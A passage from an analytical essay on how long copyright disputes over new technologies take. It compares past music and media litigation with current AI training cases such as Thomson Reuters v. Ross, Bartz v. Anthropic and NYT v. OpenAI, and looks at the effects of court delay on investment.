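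Some details in the two articles are wrong. Both place the Napster appeal in the Second Circuit, though the Ninth Circuit decided it, and both date the studios' suit against Sony to 1978 instead of 1976. They contradict each other about who appealed the first YouTube ruling; Viacom did, after losing. The companion article says a court found the music site MP3.com liable in April 2001, but the Napster judges cited both that ruling and a follow-up order dated June 2000. These errors don't change the totals, because none of the periods counted begins or ends on a wrong date.

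The choice of start and end dates matters much more. The 70 years for records run from 1901 to 1971, when Congress gave recordings their own copyright, but composers had won payment for mechanical copies of their songs in 1909. The figure for radio ends with a 1995 statute on digital transmissions, a technology that didn't exist when national radio networks began in 1924. A federal appeals court decided in 1925 that a broadcast could count as a public performance of a song. Ordinary AM and FM stations still don't have to pay for playing recordings.

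Rosenblatt and Singer measure the home-taping period from music cassettes in 1966 to a ruling about video recorders, which Sony began selling in 1975. They mention a 1992 statute on digital audio recorders but exclude it from the timeline because it hardly affected the industry.

Digital files are the most doubtful example. Rosenblatt and Singer end their timeline in 2011, when a trial judge ruled that MP3Tunes, a service that let people store their own music online, qualified for the 1998 safe harbour. In 2016 the Second Circuit set aside part of that ruling because the judge had defined repeat infringers too narrowly.

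In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose customers had shared music illegally. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly discarded the test under which a company is liable if it knows about infringement and materially contributes to it. The Ninth Circuit had used that test against Napster.

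The law courts relied on in the file-sharing cases changed 27 years after Napster's launch, so it is hard to say that it had settled after 12. Napster might still lose today, however. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, Cox won because it neither induced infringement nor provided a service tailored to it, and a court could well decide that Napster did provide one. The justices also did not change the separate rule about profiting from infringement that a company has the power to police.

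The table shows how far the results move with other defensible dates.

| Technology | Published figure | Shorter alternative | Longer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 70 (1901–1971) | 8, to payment for composers in 1909 | 117, to wider protection for old recordings in 2018 |
| Radio | 71 (1924–1995) | 1, to the 1925 appeal ruling | 94, to the same 2018 statute |
| Photocopying | 36 (1959–1995) | 17, to the rules for libraries in 1976 | n/a |
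| Home taping | 18 (1966–1984) | 9, from Sony's recorder in 1975 | 26, to the 1992 statute |
| Digital files | 12 (1999–2011) | 6, to Grokster in 2005 | 27, to Cox in 2026 |
| Streaming | 17 (2001–2018) | 7, from Spotify's US launch in 2011 | 20, to the new licence taking effect in 2021 |
| User uploads | 8 (2005–2013) | 7, to the appeal ruling in 2012 | 19, to full adoption of the EU directive in 2024 |

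*Years, counted by subtracting the first calendar year from the last.*

The downward trend disappears with the shorter alternatives. It remains with the longer ones, but recent technologies have had less time to produce long disputes. By 2026, a dispute over a technology launched in 2005 could have taken at most 21 years, while one over records could have taken 125. Some decline would therefore appear even if the law had not become faster.

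### Why streaming took longer

Streaming took 17 years, which breaks the trend even by Rosenblatt and Singer's own dates. They count from 2001, when the first services with substantial licensed catalogues appeared, although they say streaming needed smartphones and fast mobile networks before it could dominate the market. Counting from Spotify's arrival in the United States gives seven years, which is no longer an exception to the trend but is below the supposed minimum of eight.

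But the legal problem was also different. Everyone agreed that streaming services had to pay songwriters, but the services often couldn't tell whom to pay because record companies sent them recordings without reliable information about who owned the songs. The existing compulsory licence covered one composition at a time, which was manageable when companies released tens of thousands of recordings a year. By the late 2010s, services were receiving that many every day.

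Music streaming services' errors and missed payments to song owners led to lawsuits. In 2018 Congress created a single licence covering all the songs and provided for a nonprofit body, funded by the services, to find the owners and pay them. A judge could have ordered a service to pay damages but could not have set up that body. The delay in streaming is therefore evidence of how long Congress took to pass a special law, not of how long judges took to interpret an old one.

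In Rosenblatt and Singer's table, the disputes over records and radio also ended with statutes, after 70 and 71 years. Those that ended in court took 18, 12 and eight years, except photocopying, which took 36. Courts may look faster only because Congress received the problems they couldn't solve. The piano roll dispute, which Rosenblatt and Singer don't count separately, shows that Congress could act within a year of a ruling.

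Their choice of technologies also made them more likely to find long disputes. They picked technologies that disrupted the music business and left out the CD because the industry had helped to create it and it raised no important new copyright questions. A study of every new format would find many that needed no legal change. This is less of a problem for AI, since copyright owners are already suing. Eight years from ChatGPT's release would be late 2030, but Aereo shows that copyright disputes outside music can end in less than eight years.

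### The analogue and digital cases together

In the table below, docket time runs to the last full ruling on the question, and settlement time runs to the last decision that changed the technology's status in that dispute. Napster and Grokster share a settlement time because both cases were about file sharing. That time ends with the 2005 ruling because the Cox case was about internet providers.

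| Dispute | Docket time | Settlement time | Winner in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls | n/a | About 7 years (1902–1909) | Roll makers |
| Cable television | n/a | More than 8 years (to 1976) | Cable companies |
| Photocopying by government libraries | 7 years | 17 years (1959–1976) | The government |
| Photocopying by companies | 10 years | 36 years (1959–1995) | Publishers |
| Video recorders | 7 years | 9 years (1975–1984) | Sony |
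| Napster | 1 year 2 months | 6 years (1999–2005) | Record companies |
| Grokster | 3 years 9 months | 6 years (1999–2005) | Studios and record companies |
| Google Books | 10 years 1 month | 11 years (2004–2015) | Google |
| YouTube | 6 years 1 month | 8 years (2005–2013) | YouTube |
| Aereo | 2 years 4 months | 2 years (2012–2014) | Broadcasters |

*Settlement times count calendar years. The piano roll figure starts in 1902, when rolls were already a mass product.*

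Copyright owners did much better in the digital cases than in the earlier ones, winning three of the five, and those three were the fastest to be decided. Google and YouTube won after six years or more, by which time millions of people used their services. This fits Wilf-Townsend's argument about reliance, but other explanations are just as plausible. Google owned YouTube and could afford long lawsuits, and both services had stronger legal defences than Napster. Napster also lost despite its huge audience, so popularity alone was not enough to win.

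The suit against Texaco doesn't fit the pattern either, since the publishers won after ten years. Like Google Books, the other case that took a decade, it depended on whether a company's copying of published text was fair use.

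## AI copyright cases: how long they take and which systems they cover

By August 2026 copyright owners had filed 138 suits against AI companies in the United States. Wilf-Townsend cited a count of 105 in May, though the two figures may come from different tallies. Judges have ruled on fair use in only a handful of the suits, and took from ten months to almost five years to do so.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

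Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020 over training data that Ross had bought from LegalEase. Ross had first approached Thomson Reuters, which refused to deal with a competitor, according to Judge Stephanos Bibas's opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from LegalEase. Each memo set out a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, and its author labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. Trained on enough memos, the software could learn to distinguish useful passages from useless ones.

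The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame their questions. LegalEase had told them not to paste the headnotes in, but many came close to doing so. An expert for Ross identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the matching memo question, while the court opinion being summarized used quite different words. According to Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the appeal opinion, Bibas compared the texts and found 2,243 headnotes where no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

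Bibas ruled on fair use twice and changed his position. In September 2023 he left the question to a jury. According to Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS*, he considered the copying transformative if the AI only studied language patterns in the headnotes to learn how to find quotations from opinions. Shortly before the trial he postponed it and invited both sides to move for summary judgment again. In February 2025 he remarked that "wisdom does not always find me" and ruled for Thomson Reuters on the 2,243 headnotes.

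The judge's reasoning on market harm changed too. In 2023 he thought the parties had a factual dispute over whether Thomson Reuters would sell headnotes as training data. By 2025 he held that Ross had not produced enough evidence that Thomson Reuters wouldn't, as JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn't Say About Fair Use* explains. The rulings came 17 months apart, but both concerned the same search engine, which Ross had closed in 2021.

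Bibas then asked the Third Circuit to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether the copying was fair use. The docket in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists 22 briefs from outsiders, 10 for Ross and 12 for Thomson Reuters. The film studios, record companies and book publishers all backed Thomson Reuters. They were presumably concerned mainly with what the judges would write, since nobody had been able to use Ross's search engine for five years.

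The judges affirmed on 29 September 2026, in the first appeal ruling on AI training. Claims Journal reported that their reasoning was sealed at first, so for a short time other companies knew the result but not the reasons for it.

Ross argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which it used only to train its software. The judges accepted that this "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" but called it "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI* (2026). Ross was still using Westlaw's editorial work to build a product that did what Westlaw does.

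On market harm, the judges had evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw. Ross ran advertisements comparing the two, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The judges also counted the market in licences to train AI on headnotes, which they called "rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI products on the headnotes, and the judges held that the lack of licences to other companies did not prove that no market existed.

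In the opinion's opening summary, Montgomery-Reeves rests the decision on Ross's aim of competing directly and on the close similarity of purpose. Thomson Reuters lost customers to Ross as well as possible licence fees, so the judges didn't have to decide whether lost fees alone would be enough to rule out fair use. Mills's reading, that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, is therefore too broad. Mills also wrongly states that the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling in *Bartz*, a California case that ended in a settlement.

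They also limited the decision to the kind of system before them. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's product "was not a generative AI". Lawyers still expect the parties in other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Mondaq's *AI training fair use and the burdens of being first* had already argued that many of the 2025 ruling's findings didn't depend on whether the AI was generative. Copying at the training stage, for example, raises much the same questions for a chatbot as for a search engine.

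The precedent is not secure yet. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that Ross has asked all the active judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the three who decided it "asked the wrong question" at every turn. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, had filed a brief supporting Ross. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright to wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. That doctrine could plausibly apply to a one-sentence summary of a legal rule. If the full court agreed, Thomson Reuters could lose without any court needing to decide fair use.

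### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on fair use in generative AI cases in the same week of June 2025. Three authors, led by Andrea Bartz, had sued Anthropic in August 2024 over the books it used to train Claude, and Judge William Alsup ruled ten months later. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, were suing Meta over its Llama models in a case that began in July 2023, and Judge Vince Chhabria took nearly two years to rule.

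The two judges agreed that using a book to teach a model how language works was highly transformative, because the model is meant to produce new text, not to give people the book. Neither case included evidence that the model gave users substantial parts of the plaintiffs' books. In *Kadrey*, tests designed to make Llama reproduce the books yielded no more than about 50 words at a time. Both judges also refused to count the licence fees that the authors could have charged for training, because that argument is circular, like the one that succeeded against Texaco.

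The California rulings can be reconciled with the Ross appeal, despite the apparent conflict, because the Third Circuit found the use in Ross barely transformative, while the California judges found the uses before them highly transformative. A court could count lost licence fees when a company uses material for much the same purpose as the original, as Texaco did with its photocopies, and disregard them when the purpose is new. If the Ninth Circuit refused to count them for any kind of training, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to step in.

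The judges disagreed about pirated copies. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It later also bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup treated each kind of copying as a separate use. He held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic had kept some pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them.

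Meta had also used pirate sites, but Chhabria considered the downloading together with the training it was for. According to *Training on Trial* (2026), whether Meta had obtained the books unlawfully "was not determinative" for him. The difference was costly for Anthropic, which settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, while Meta won summary judgment on the claim that its training copies infringed.

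They disagreed even more sharply about market dilution, the theory that a model hurts authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of those books copies theirs. Alsup rejected the theory. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Chhabria objected that a company using a model needs few people and little time to produce a huge number of books. He thought dilution might barely affect a famous novelist's sales but could still keep a new novelist from finding readers.

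Chhabria nonetheless ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs had hardly argued dilution and offered no useful evidence of it. He wrote that they "made the wrong arguments" and that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. A company that read only the result would have learned that Meta could train on pirated books, but would have missed the signs in the opinion that the next plaintiffs might well win.

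Neither ruling binds another judge, and Chhabria's finding about the evidence applies only to thirteen authors.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, three months after the Authors Guild sued over novels. A panel of judges later assigned these and similar suits to one judge in Manhattan. The companies asked for summary judgment in September 2026, nearly three years after the Times sued.

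The US government supported OpenAI and Microsoft that month, telling the judge that training generative tools on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The government is not a party, and its view doesn't bind the judge.

The news publishers replied on 23 October with a 76-page brief, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises. They object to the copying of articles for training and for retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up articles when somebody asks a question and bases its answer on them. The publishers argue that both uses have the same purpose as a newspaper, which is to deliver news to readers. They also argue that the companies had no good reason to take the articles, because the companies' own experts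 admitted that the models could have learned to generalise without any news articles.

The defendants' side treats training as analysis. The Computer and Communications Industry Association told the judge that companies copy the works to study them, not "to be consumed or distributed", according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Several of the briefs OpenAI quoted also dispute the market dilution argument, but OpenAI chose which briefs to quote and left out any filed for the publishers.

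It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and asked to file a brief supporting neither side. Wikimedia argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. The judge could plausibly split the case this way, because training and retrieval make separate copies at different times, and retrieval can give a reader today's article instead of sending them to the newspaper.

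The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and argue that each article counts as a separate work. At the usual statutory minimum of $750 a work, that comes to $8.1 billion before any increase for deliberate infringement. Wilf-Townsend predicts that judges will not cripple a major industry. With this much money at stake, an appeal would be a much better test of that prediction than Ross.

The judge had not ruled as of November 2026. If a ruling came in early 2027 and either side appealed immediately, the Second Circuit, at its median pace, would decide the appeal in mid-2028, four and a half years after the Times sued.

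### Britain, Germany and the European Union

European courts have moved at similar speeds under different laws. Getty Images sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion in London in January 2023, but had to drop its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not itself an "infringing copy" under UK law because it did not store the photographs, but gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. A week later a Munich court reached nearly the opposite result in a suit filed a year earlier by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost exactly in answer to simple prompts, and the court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them. It also held that the EU's exception for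 text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, does not cover memorised text. A Hungarian court has referred questions about a Google chatbot and news articles to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation would bind courts in all 27 member states. US trial judges have no comparable way to obtain an interpretation that binds courts nationwide.

### Who owns what a model produces

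Courts have given a firmer answer on whether AI can be an author than on whether training AI on copyrighted work is legal. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture that he said his software had made by itself. The Office refused, and he sued in June 2022. In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a copyrighted work needs a human author.

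Thaler's software was much older than the image generators people were using by 2025, but the ruling didn't depend on how good the software was, because the judges were interpreting the word "author" in the Copyright Act. They left open how much a person has to contribute when using AI as a tool. That question matters to far more people, and the answer depends much more on what the tool does.

### How much AI changes during a lawsuit

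This table compares the systems in each case with those on offer at the ruling, or in November 2026 for the OpenAI cases.

| Case | Filed | Latest ruling on the question | Months | Systems in evidence | Systems available by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | May 2020 | September 2026 (appeal) | 77 | Search engine closed in 2021 | Legal assistants that write answers |
| *Thaler v. Perlmutter* | June 2022 | March 2025 (appeal) | 33 | Thaler's own image software | Midjourney, DALL-E 3 |
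| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | January 2023 | November 2025 | 34 | Early versions of Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | July 2023 | June 2025 | 24 | Llama 1 to 3 | Llama 4 |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | December 2023 | None | 35 so far | GPT-4 and earlier models in the first complaint | GPT-6 series |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | June 2025 | 10 | Claude models from 2023 on | Claude 4 |
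| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | November 2024 | November 2025 | 12 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | GPT-5 |

A list of version numbers doesn't show how large the changes were. One way to estimate that is to assume that some measure of AI ability doubles at a steady rate. If T is the docket time and d is the capability doubling time, both in months, then during the case the measure grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

METR, a research group that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of d. It times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 update it put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. The table uses both figures, and a much slower rate for comparison.

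| Case | Docket time | Growth if d = 4.3 months | Growth if d = 7 months | Growth if d = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz | 10 months | 5 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| Kadrey | 24 months | 48 times | 11 times | 4 times |
| New York Times, so far | 35 months | 280 times | 32 times | 8 times |
| Ross, to the appeal ruling | 77 months | n/a | 2,048 times | 85 times |

*Rounded. The fastest rate describes only the period since 2023, so it doesn't apply to the whole of the Ross case.*

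If the best model could do tasks that take a person one minute when Thomson Reuters sued, and that length doubled every seven months, the best model at the time of the appeal ruling could do tasks that take a person 34 hours.

Growth depends heavily on the doubling time, d, because halving d squares the growth. Over a case as long as the Times's, growth at the two METR rates differs by a factor of nearly nine. But appeals are slow at any plausible doubling time. The median appeal in the Second Circuit takes 15.9 months for the appeal alone, which allows growth of about 13 times at the faster METR rate and about five times at the slower one. To keep growth under a factor of four, a court would have to finish in less than two doubling times, or about nine months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower. Alsup's ten months would be quick enough at the slower rate but not at the faster one. Counted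 from the first filing, the median appeal from a trial court in New York or California takes more than twice as long as that.

### Why the calculation overstates the problem

The formula counts from the complaint, but a judge can consider some later developments. When the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* sued, Meta had released only its first Llama model, but the evidence eventually covered two later generations, so the growth between the close of evidence and the ruling matters more than the growth since filing. *Ross* needs the opposite correction, because development of the product stopped in 2021 and the evidence was more than five years old at the appeal ruling.

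METR's measure is also a poor guide to copyright, because the length of programming task a model can finish does not affect whether people buy novels. Some kinds of substitution may reach a limit. Once a chatbot summarises the news well enough that a reader stops opening the newspaper, the newspaper loses nothing more from that reader when the chatbot improves.

Whether copying needs permission may not depend on how capable the model is. A company that trains a weak model on a million books makes the same copies as one that trains a strong model on them. If Alsup and Chhabria are right that training is highly transformative because the model learns from a book to write something else, their reasoning applies to later models too. The rule that Thaler's software cannot be an author also applies to far more capable programs.

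Market harm, by contrast, depends on how well the model writes. A 2020 model that became incoherent after a page could not compete with a novelist, but a model that writes a readable thriller can. Chhabria's theory of dilution depends on how many readers would accept the model's writing. His finding that the authors had no evidence of dilution in 2025 is therefore of very little use to a court assessing market harm in 2027.

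Market evidence is likely to shift mainly against developers. Better models compete with more kinds of writing, and every licence that a publisher sells makes it harder to argue that no licensing market exists. The same thing happened with photocopying once publishers began selling licences. A developer that wins because plaintiffs couldn't prove harm should therefore expect another suit over a later model. Later evidence is less likely to help a developer that has lost on market harm, though it can sometimes fix the problem itself, for example by filtering out song lyrics that its model recites.

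### Which holdings still apply to newer systems

Later judges have to follow an appeals court's reading of the law but generally not its findings about one product or market, so how long a ruling stays useful depends on how much of it is a statement of law. The table sorts the main holdings on that basis.

| Holding | A newer model trained in the same way | Retrieval | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copyrighted work needs a human author (Thaler) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
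| Keeping a permanent library of pirated books is not fair use (Bartz) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Editors' summaries of public documents can have copyright (Ross) | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Building a direct competitor from its rival's material is not fair use (Ross) | Applies if the product competes directly | Probably applies | Probably applies |
| Teaching a model language is highly transformative (Bartz, Kadrey) | Mostly applies | Doesn't apply | Covers only the underlying model |
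| Lost fees for training licences can count as harm (Ross) | Depends on the licensing market | Depends on a separate market | Depends on a separate market |
| A model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy (GEMA) | Applies if it memorises them | Applies only to the underlying model | Applies only to the underlying model |
| The authors had no evidence of dilution (Kadrey) | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

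*An assessment of how far the reasoning extends, not of which courts have to follow it.*

The holdings in the first three rows do not depend on how well a system performs. The piracy holding in *Bartz* is about how a company gets a book and whether it keeps it, so it would apply to any company that stores books in the same way. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers, who sued Anthropic in October 2026, accuse the company of getting round technical protections on their websites as well as copying their articles. If the claim about technical protections succeeds, the ruling could remain useful for a long time, because it too would concern the method of collection rather than the resulting model.

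A ruling on AI training can remain correct but become incomplete when systems use retrieval. Alsup and Chhabria decided whether a company may copy a book once to train a model. Their California rulings don't address the new copy a chatbot makes when it fetches a newspaper article to answer a question for a reader who might otherwise have opened the article. The Ross ruling doesn't help much either. Ross's product was a retrieval system, but the court opinions it showed to users had no copyright.

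The closest older precedent is Google Books, where the judges allowed Google to show short passages because the passages were a poor substitute for the book. Whether a chatbot's answer is a poor substitute for an article depends on how long it is, how closely it follows the original and whether the reader goes on to the source. A software update can change all three, so a ruling on one version may not cover the next. A judge who approved one version could reduce this problem by naming the features that made it acceptable, such as a limit on quotation or a prominent link. Companies could then tell whether the next version qualified.

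Agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, raise questions that courts did not have to answer in any of these cases. An agent might log in to a newspaper with its user's paid subscription, read thirty articles and write a two-page report. The user has lawful access to the articles, as a Betamax owner had to the broadcast, and the articles may never leave the user's account. But the newspaper loses the visits, and the company that runs the agent profits from each report. Before considering fair use, a court would have to decide whether the user or the company made the copies. The Second Circuit faced a similar question about Cablevision's remote recorders in 2008, but Aereo built a business on that decision and lost in the Supreme Court in 2014.

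AI agents are already arriving. In autumn 2026, TechSpot reported on always-on agents from OpenAI while the parties to the New York case were still arguing over how the company had trained the models behind ChatGPT. A ruling in that case could settle much of the dispute over training and still leave publishers needing to file a new lawsuit over agents.

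## What waiting for a ruling does to companies, and how it could be shortened

A company can usually continue a disputed practice until a judge orders it to stop, provided it can pay its staff in the meantime. Ross couldn't, and in December 2020 its founders announced that they were closing its search engine. They complained about the cost of litigation, but according to ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020), the company had insurance for its legal costs and would keep fighting the case. It ran out of money because it couldn't raise another round of investment during the lawsuit. LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down Under Pressure of Thomson Reuters* (2020) reports that the suit also made it hard to look for a buyer. Investors had an obvious reason to stay away, since a judge could have ordered the product off the market, though founders of a failing business may also be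 quick to blame a rival.

The largest AI developers had no such trouble. Copyright owners were suing Anthropic, but its annualised revenue, as Wilf-Townsend points out, rose from $4 billion to $9 billion in the second half of 2025 and reached nearly $20 billion by the end of March 2026. In the first months of 2026, the docket in the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft grew from entry 1,082, a letter asking for some of the output of Microsoft's Copilot, to entry 1,266, a letter about questioning an expert witness.

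Delay can also hurt a large company if its opponent has already acted. The Defense Department's supply chain label would have damaged Anthropic for as long as the case lasted if a judge hadn't quickly suspended it. Asking whether a company may keep operating during the case, and whether it needs other people's money to do so, usually helps predict who will benefit from slow courts. Wilf-Townsend's conclusion that nobody can tell in advance therefore seems too pessimistic.

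### Investment after the Cablevision ruling

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that kept each customer's recordings on its own servers instead of in a box under the television. Networks and studios sued that May and won in the trial court. The Second Circuit reversed in August 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2009. Investors in cloud computing paid attention, because start-ups that store customers' files inevitably store some copyrighted ones.

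*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) examines venture capital investment in 243 cloud companies. Cloud companies' share of US venture investment in information technology averaged about 3.2% from early 2006 to mid-2008 and about 6.3% over the next two and a half years. In the European Union, where the ruling had no force, the share rose from about 1.2% to 1.8%. The US share rose by about 2.6 percentage points more than the EU share, a difference worth roughly $728 million over the two and a half years. Comparing dollars instead of shares raised the estimate to about $1.3 billion.

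Some of the study's checks support the idea that the ruling caused the increase. Investment rose for companies that store customers' files but not clearly for those that sell ready-made software, and internet companies in general saw no similar increase. Investment also rose more in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the ruling was binding, than in the rest of the country. Shares in 25 listed cloud companies gained 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected over two days.

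The size of the estimate is harder to believe. US cloud companies received about $1.85 billion over those two and a half years, so the ruling would account for about 40% of that under the lower figure and about 70% under the higher one. Lehman Brothers collapsed six weeks after the ruling, and the financial crisis may have affected American and European investors differently. The European comparison also involves small sums, about $7 million a quarter before the ruling, so a few deals could change it considerably.

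Courts in France and Germany ruled against similar online recorders, and Lerner and Rafert report the opposite effect there. They estimate that over two years French cloud companies received about $16 million less, and German ones about $3 million less, than they would have if investment had followed the trend elsewhere in the EU. But neither country had any recorded cloud investment just before its ruling, so investment could not have fallen.

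| Place | Ruling on online recorders | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For the company, August 2008 | $131.0 million | $184.7 million |
| European Union | No EU-wide ruling | $7.0 million | $8.9 million |
| France | Against the company, November 2008 | None | $0.45 million |
| Germany | Against the company, May 2006 | None | None to 2008; $0.30 million if 2009 and 2010 are included |

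*Average venture investment in cloud companies per quarter. The periods start in 2006, or in 2004 for Germany, and end in 2010 except where stated.*

The study is weak evidence about delay, because it mainly compares rulings that favoured technology companies with rulings that did not, rather than early rulings with late ones. The French courts were very fast. Wizzgo launched its recorder in May 2008 and lost its last case that November. Wizzgo then closed, and so did similar French services. Investors seem to want a favourable ruling more than a quick one. Lerner and Rafert acknowledge that they can't tell whether society gained overall, since they didn't observe investment by large companies or the effect on new films and programmes.

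The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, helped pay for the research. According to Yelderman's *The Supreme Court's Fragile Copyright Law* (2023), the group had cited a 2011 version, which was also industry-funded, when it asked the Supreme Court to rule for Aereo. The group is now supporting OpenAI in New York.

### Interviews about Napster

Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, interviewed 31 executives, founders and investors about what happened to digital music after the Napster injunction. He concluded in 2012 that the ruling had reduced innovation and left a venture capital "wasteland", according to Copyright Evidence's *Carrier (2012)*. Google, which was defending YouTube against Viacom at the time, funded the work through a research award, according to the Rutgers press release *Innovation trumped by copyright law* (2012).

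The choice of interviewees matters a lot in a study this small. TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation* names a former head of Napster and the founder of MP3Tunes among the interviewees, both of whom had run companies the record labels sued. But Carrier also interviewed label executives and Hilary Rosen, a former head of the labels' trade group. He kept the quotations anonymous. Carrier (2013) explains in *Copyright and Innovation* that 28 of the 31 interviewees confirmed their quotations or suggested small corrections, and that the law review checked the other three interviewees' quotations against recordings.

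Marks, the trade group's general counsel, disputed the finding in *Debunking the "Stifling Innovation" Myth*. He noted that media and entertainment companies received 4.6% of all venture investment before the Grokster ruling and 7.1% after it. Carrier correctly replied that this category includes televisions, sports facilities and online medical news, but he had no count of digital music deals to offer instead. The claim of a "wasteland" therefore relies on people's memories of events up to a decade earlier.

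The interviews are better evidence of why investors were afraid. Record companies sued Napster's investors as well as Napster, and Lerner and Rafert cite an estimate that the investors paid a nine-figure sum to settle. One person told Carrier of being threatened with a personal lawsuit and warned that the defence would cost $15 million to $20 million. Damages frightened people too, since a court can award up to $150,000 for each work. According to a review of Carrier's article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Viacom's claim over 160,000 clips exposed Google to as much as $24 billion. Google could afford to fight the claim, but a start-up would probably have folded.

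In digital music, unclear law mostly helped the plaintiffs. A label executive told Carrier that where the law was unclear, they would defend "the most aggressive interpretation based on my rights". Unclear law now helps the largest AI developers instead, because they have enough money to keep going. Smaller developers, like Ross, are still in much the same position as the music start-ups.

### Whether judges protect what companies have built

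Wilf-Townsend expects judges to hesitate before ruling against an industry in which people have invested so much. The Aereo case gives some evidence on this. Aereo's investors had put nearly $100 million into a system designed to comply with the Cablevision ruling. The trial judge mentioned that reliance when she refused to shut Aereo down, and the Second Circuit noted that many other companies had also relied on Cablevision. But when the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, no justice discussed the reliance argument.

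Yelderman shows that this is normal for the justices in copyright cases. In 1990 they ruled against film studios that had relied on a 1977 Second Circuit decision about films based on the work of dead authors. In 2013 they allowed people to resell textbooks that a publisher had made and sold abroad, although the Ninth Circuit had supported publishers on that question for more than 20 years. The justices give great weight to reliance on their own precedents but have given none, at least openly, to reliance on appeals court precedents.

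AI developers have an even weaker legal claim, since they began training without any appeals court ruling in their favour. But Wilf-Townsend's argument is more about the size of the consequences than about legal doctrine. Few people used Aereo, and the film and textbook industries could survive their defeats. Lower courts will also decide the AI cases first, and reliance did help Aereo there. The Supreme Court cases therefore show that a large investment doesn't guarantee a win, but not how judges would treat one as large as the investment in AI.

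### Licences signed during a lawsuit

Copyright owners can also use the wait to strengthen their position. OpenAI agreed to license part of the Associated Press's archive in July 2023 and reached a deal with the German publisher Axel Springer that December, two weeks before the New York Times sued OpenAI. The Times licensed its own articles to Amazon in May 2025, while that suit was pending.

Such a deal can help prove market harm. If Amazon pays for articles, the Times can argue that OpenAI's unpaid copying deprived it of a fee, an argument that worked against Texaco. The Third Circuit accepted a similar argument in the Ross case without any signed licences, so a publisher with signed licences should have an easier time there. The contracts would matter less before a judge who agrees with Alsup and Chhabria that lost training fees don't count as market harm.

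OpenAI can answer that these contracts cover more than training. Amazon's also covers displaying summaries and short excerpts, and an AI company may also pay for a reliable feed of new articles or to avoid being sued. A judge would have to work out how much of the price was for permission to train. That can be difficult even with the full contract, which outsiders rarely see.

A licence that protects a developer from one publisher therefore becomes something the other publishers can use as evidence. This weakens the case for expecting delay to favour developers, because although AI companies will have invested more by the time an appeals court rules, publishers will also have sold more licences. Those licences would also give a judge a less drastic choice than Wilf-Townsend fears. If publishers are already selling training rights at a known price, a judge who rules against a developer could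 order it to pay without making it withdraw its models.

### Where the time goes

Some AI suits began with arguments over which court should hear them. The New York Times's case was then consolidated with others. Consolidation saves OpenAI from producing the same evidence in several cities and reduces the risk of contradictory early rulings, but a plaintiff who is ready for a decision may have to wait for the others.

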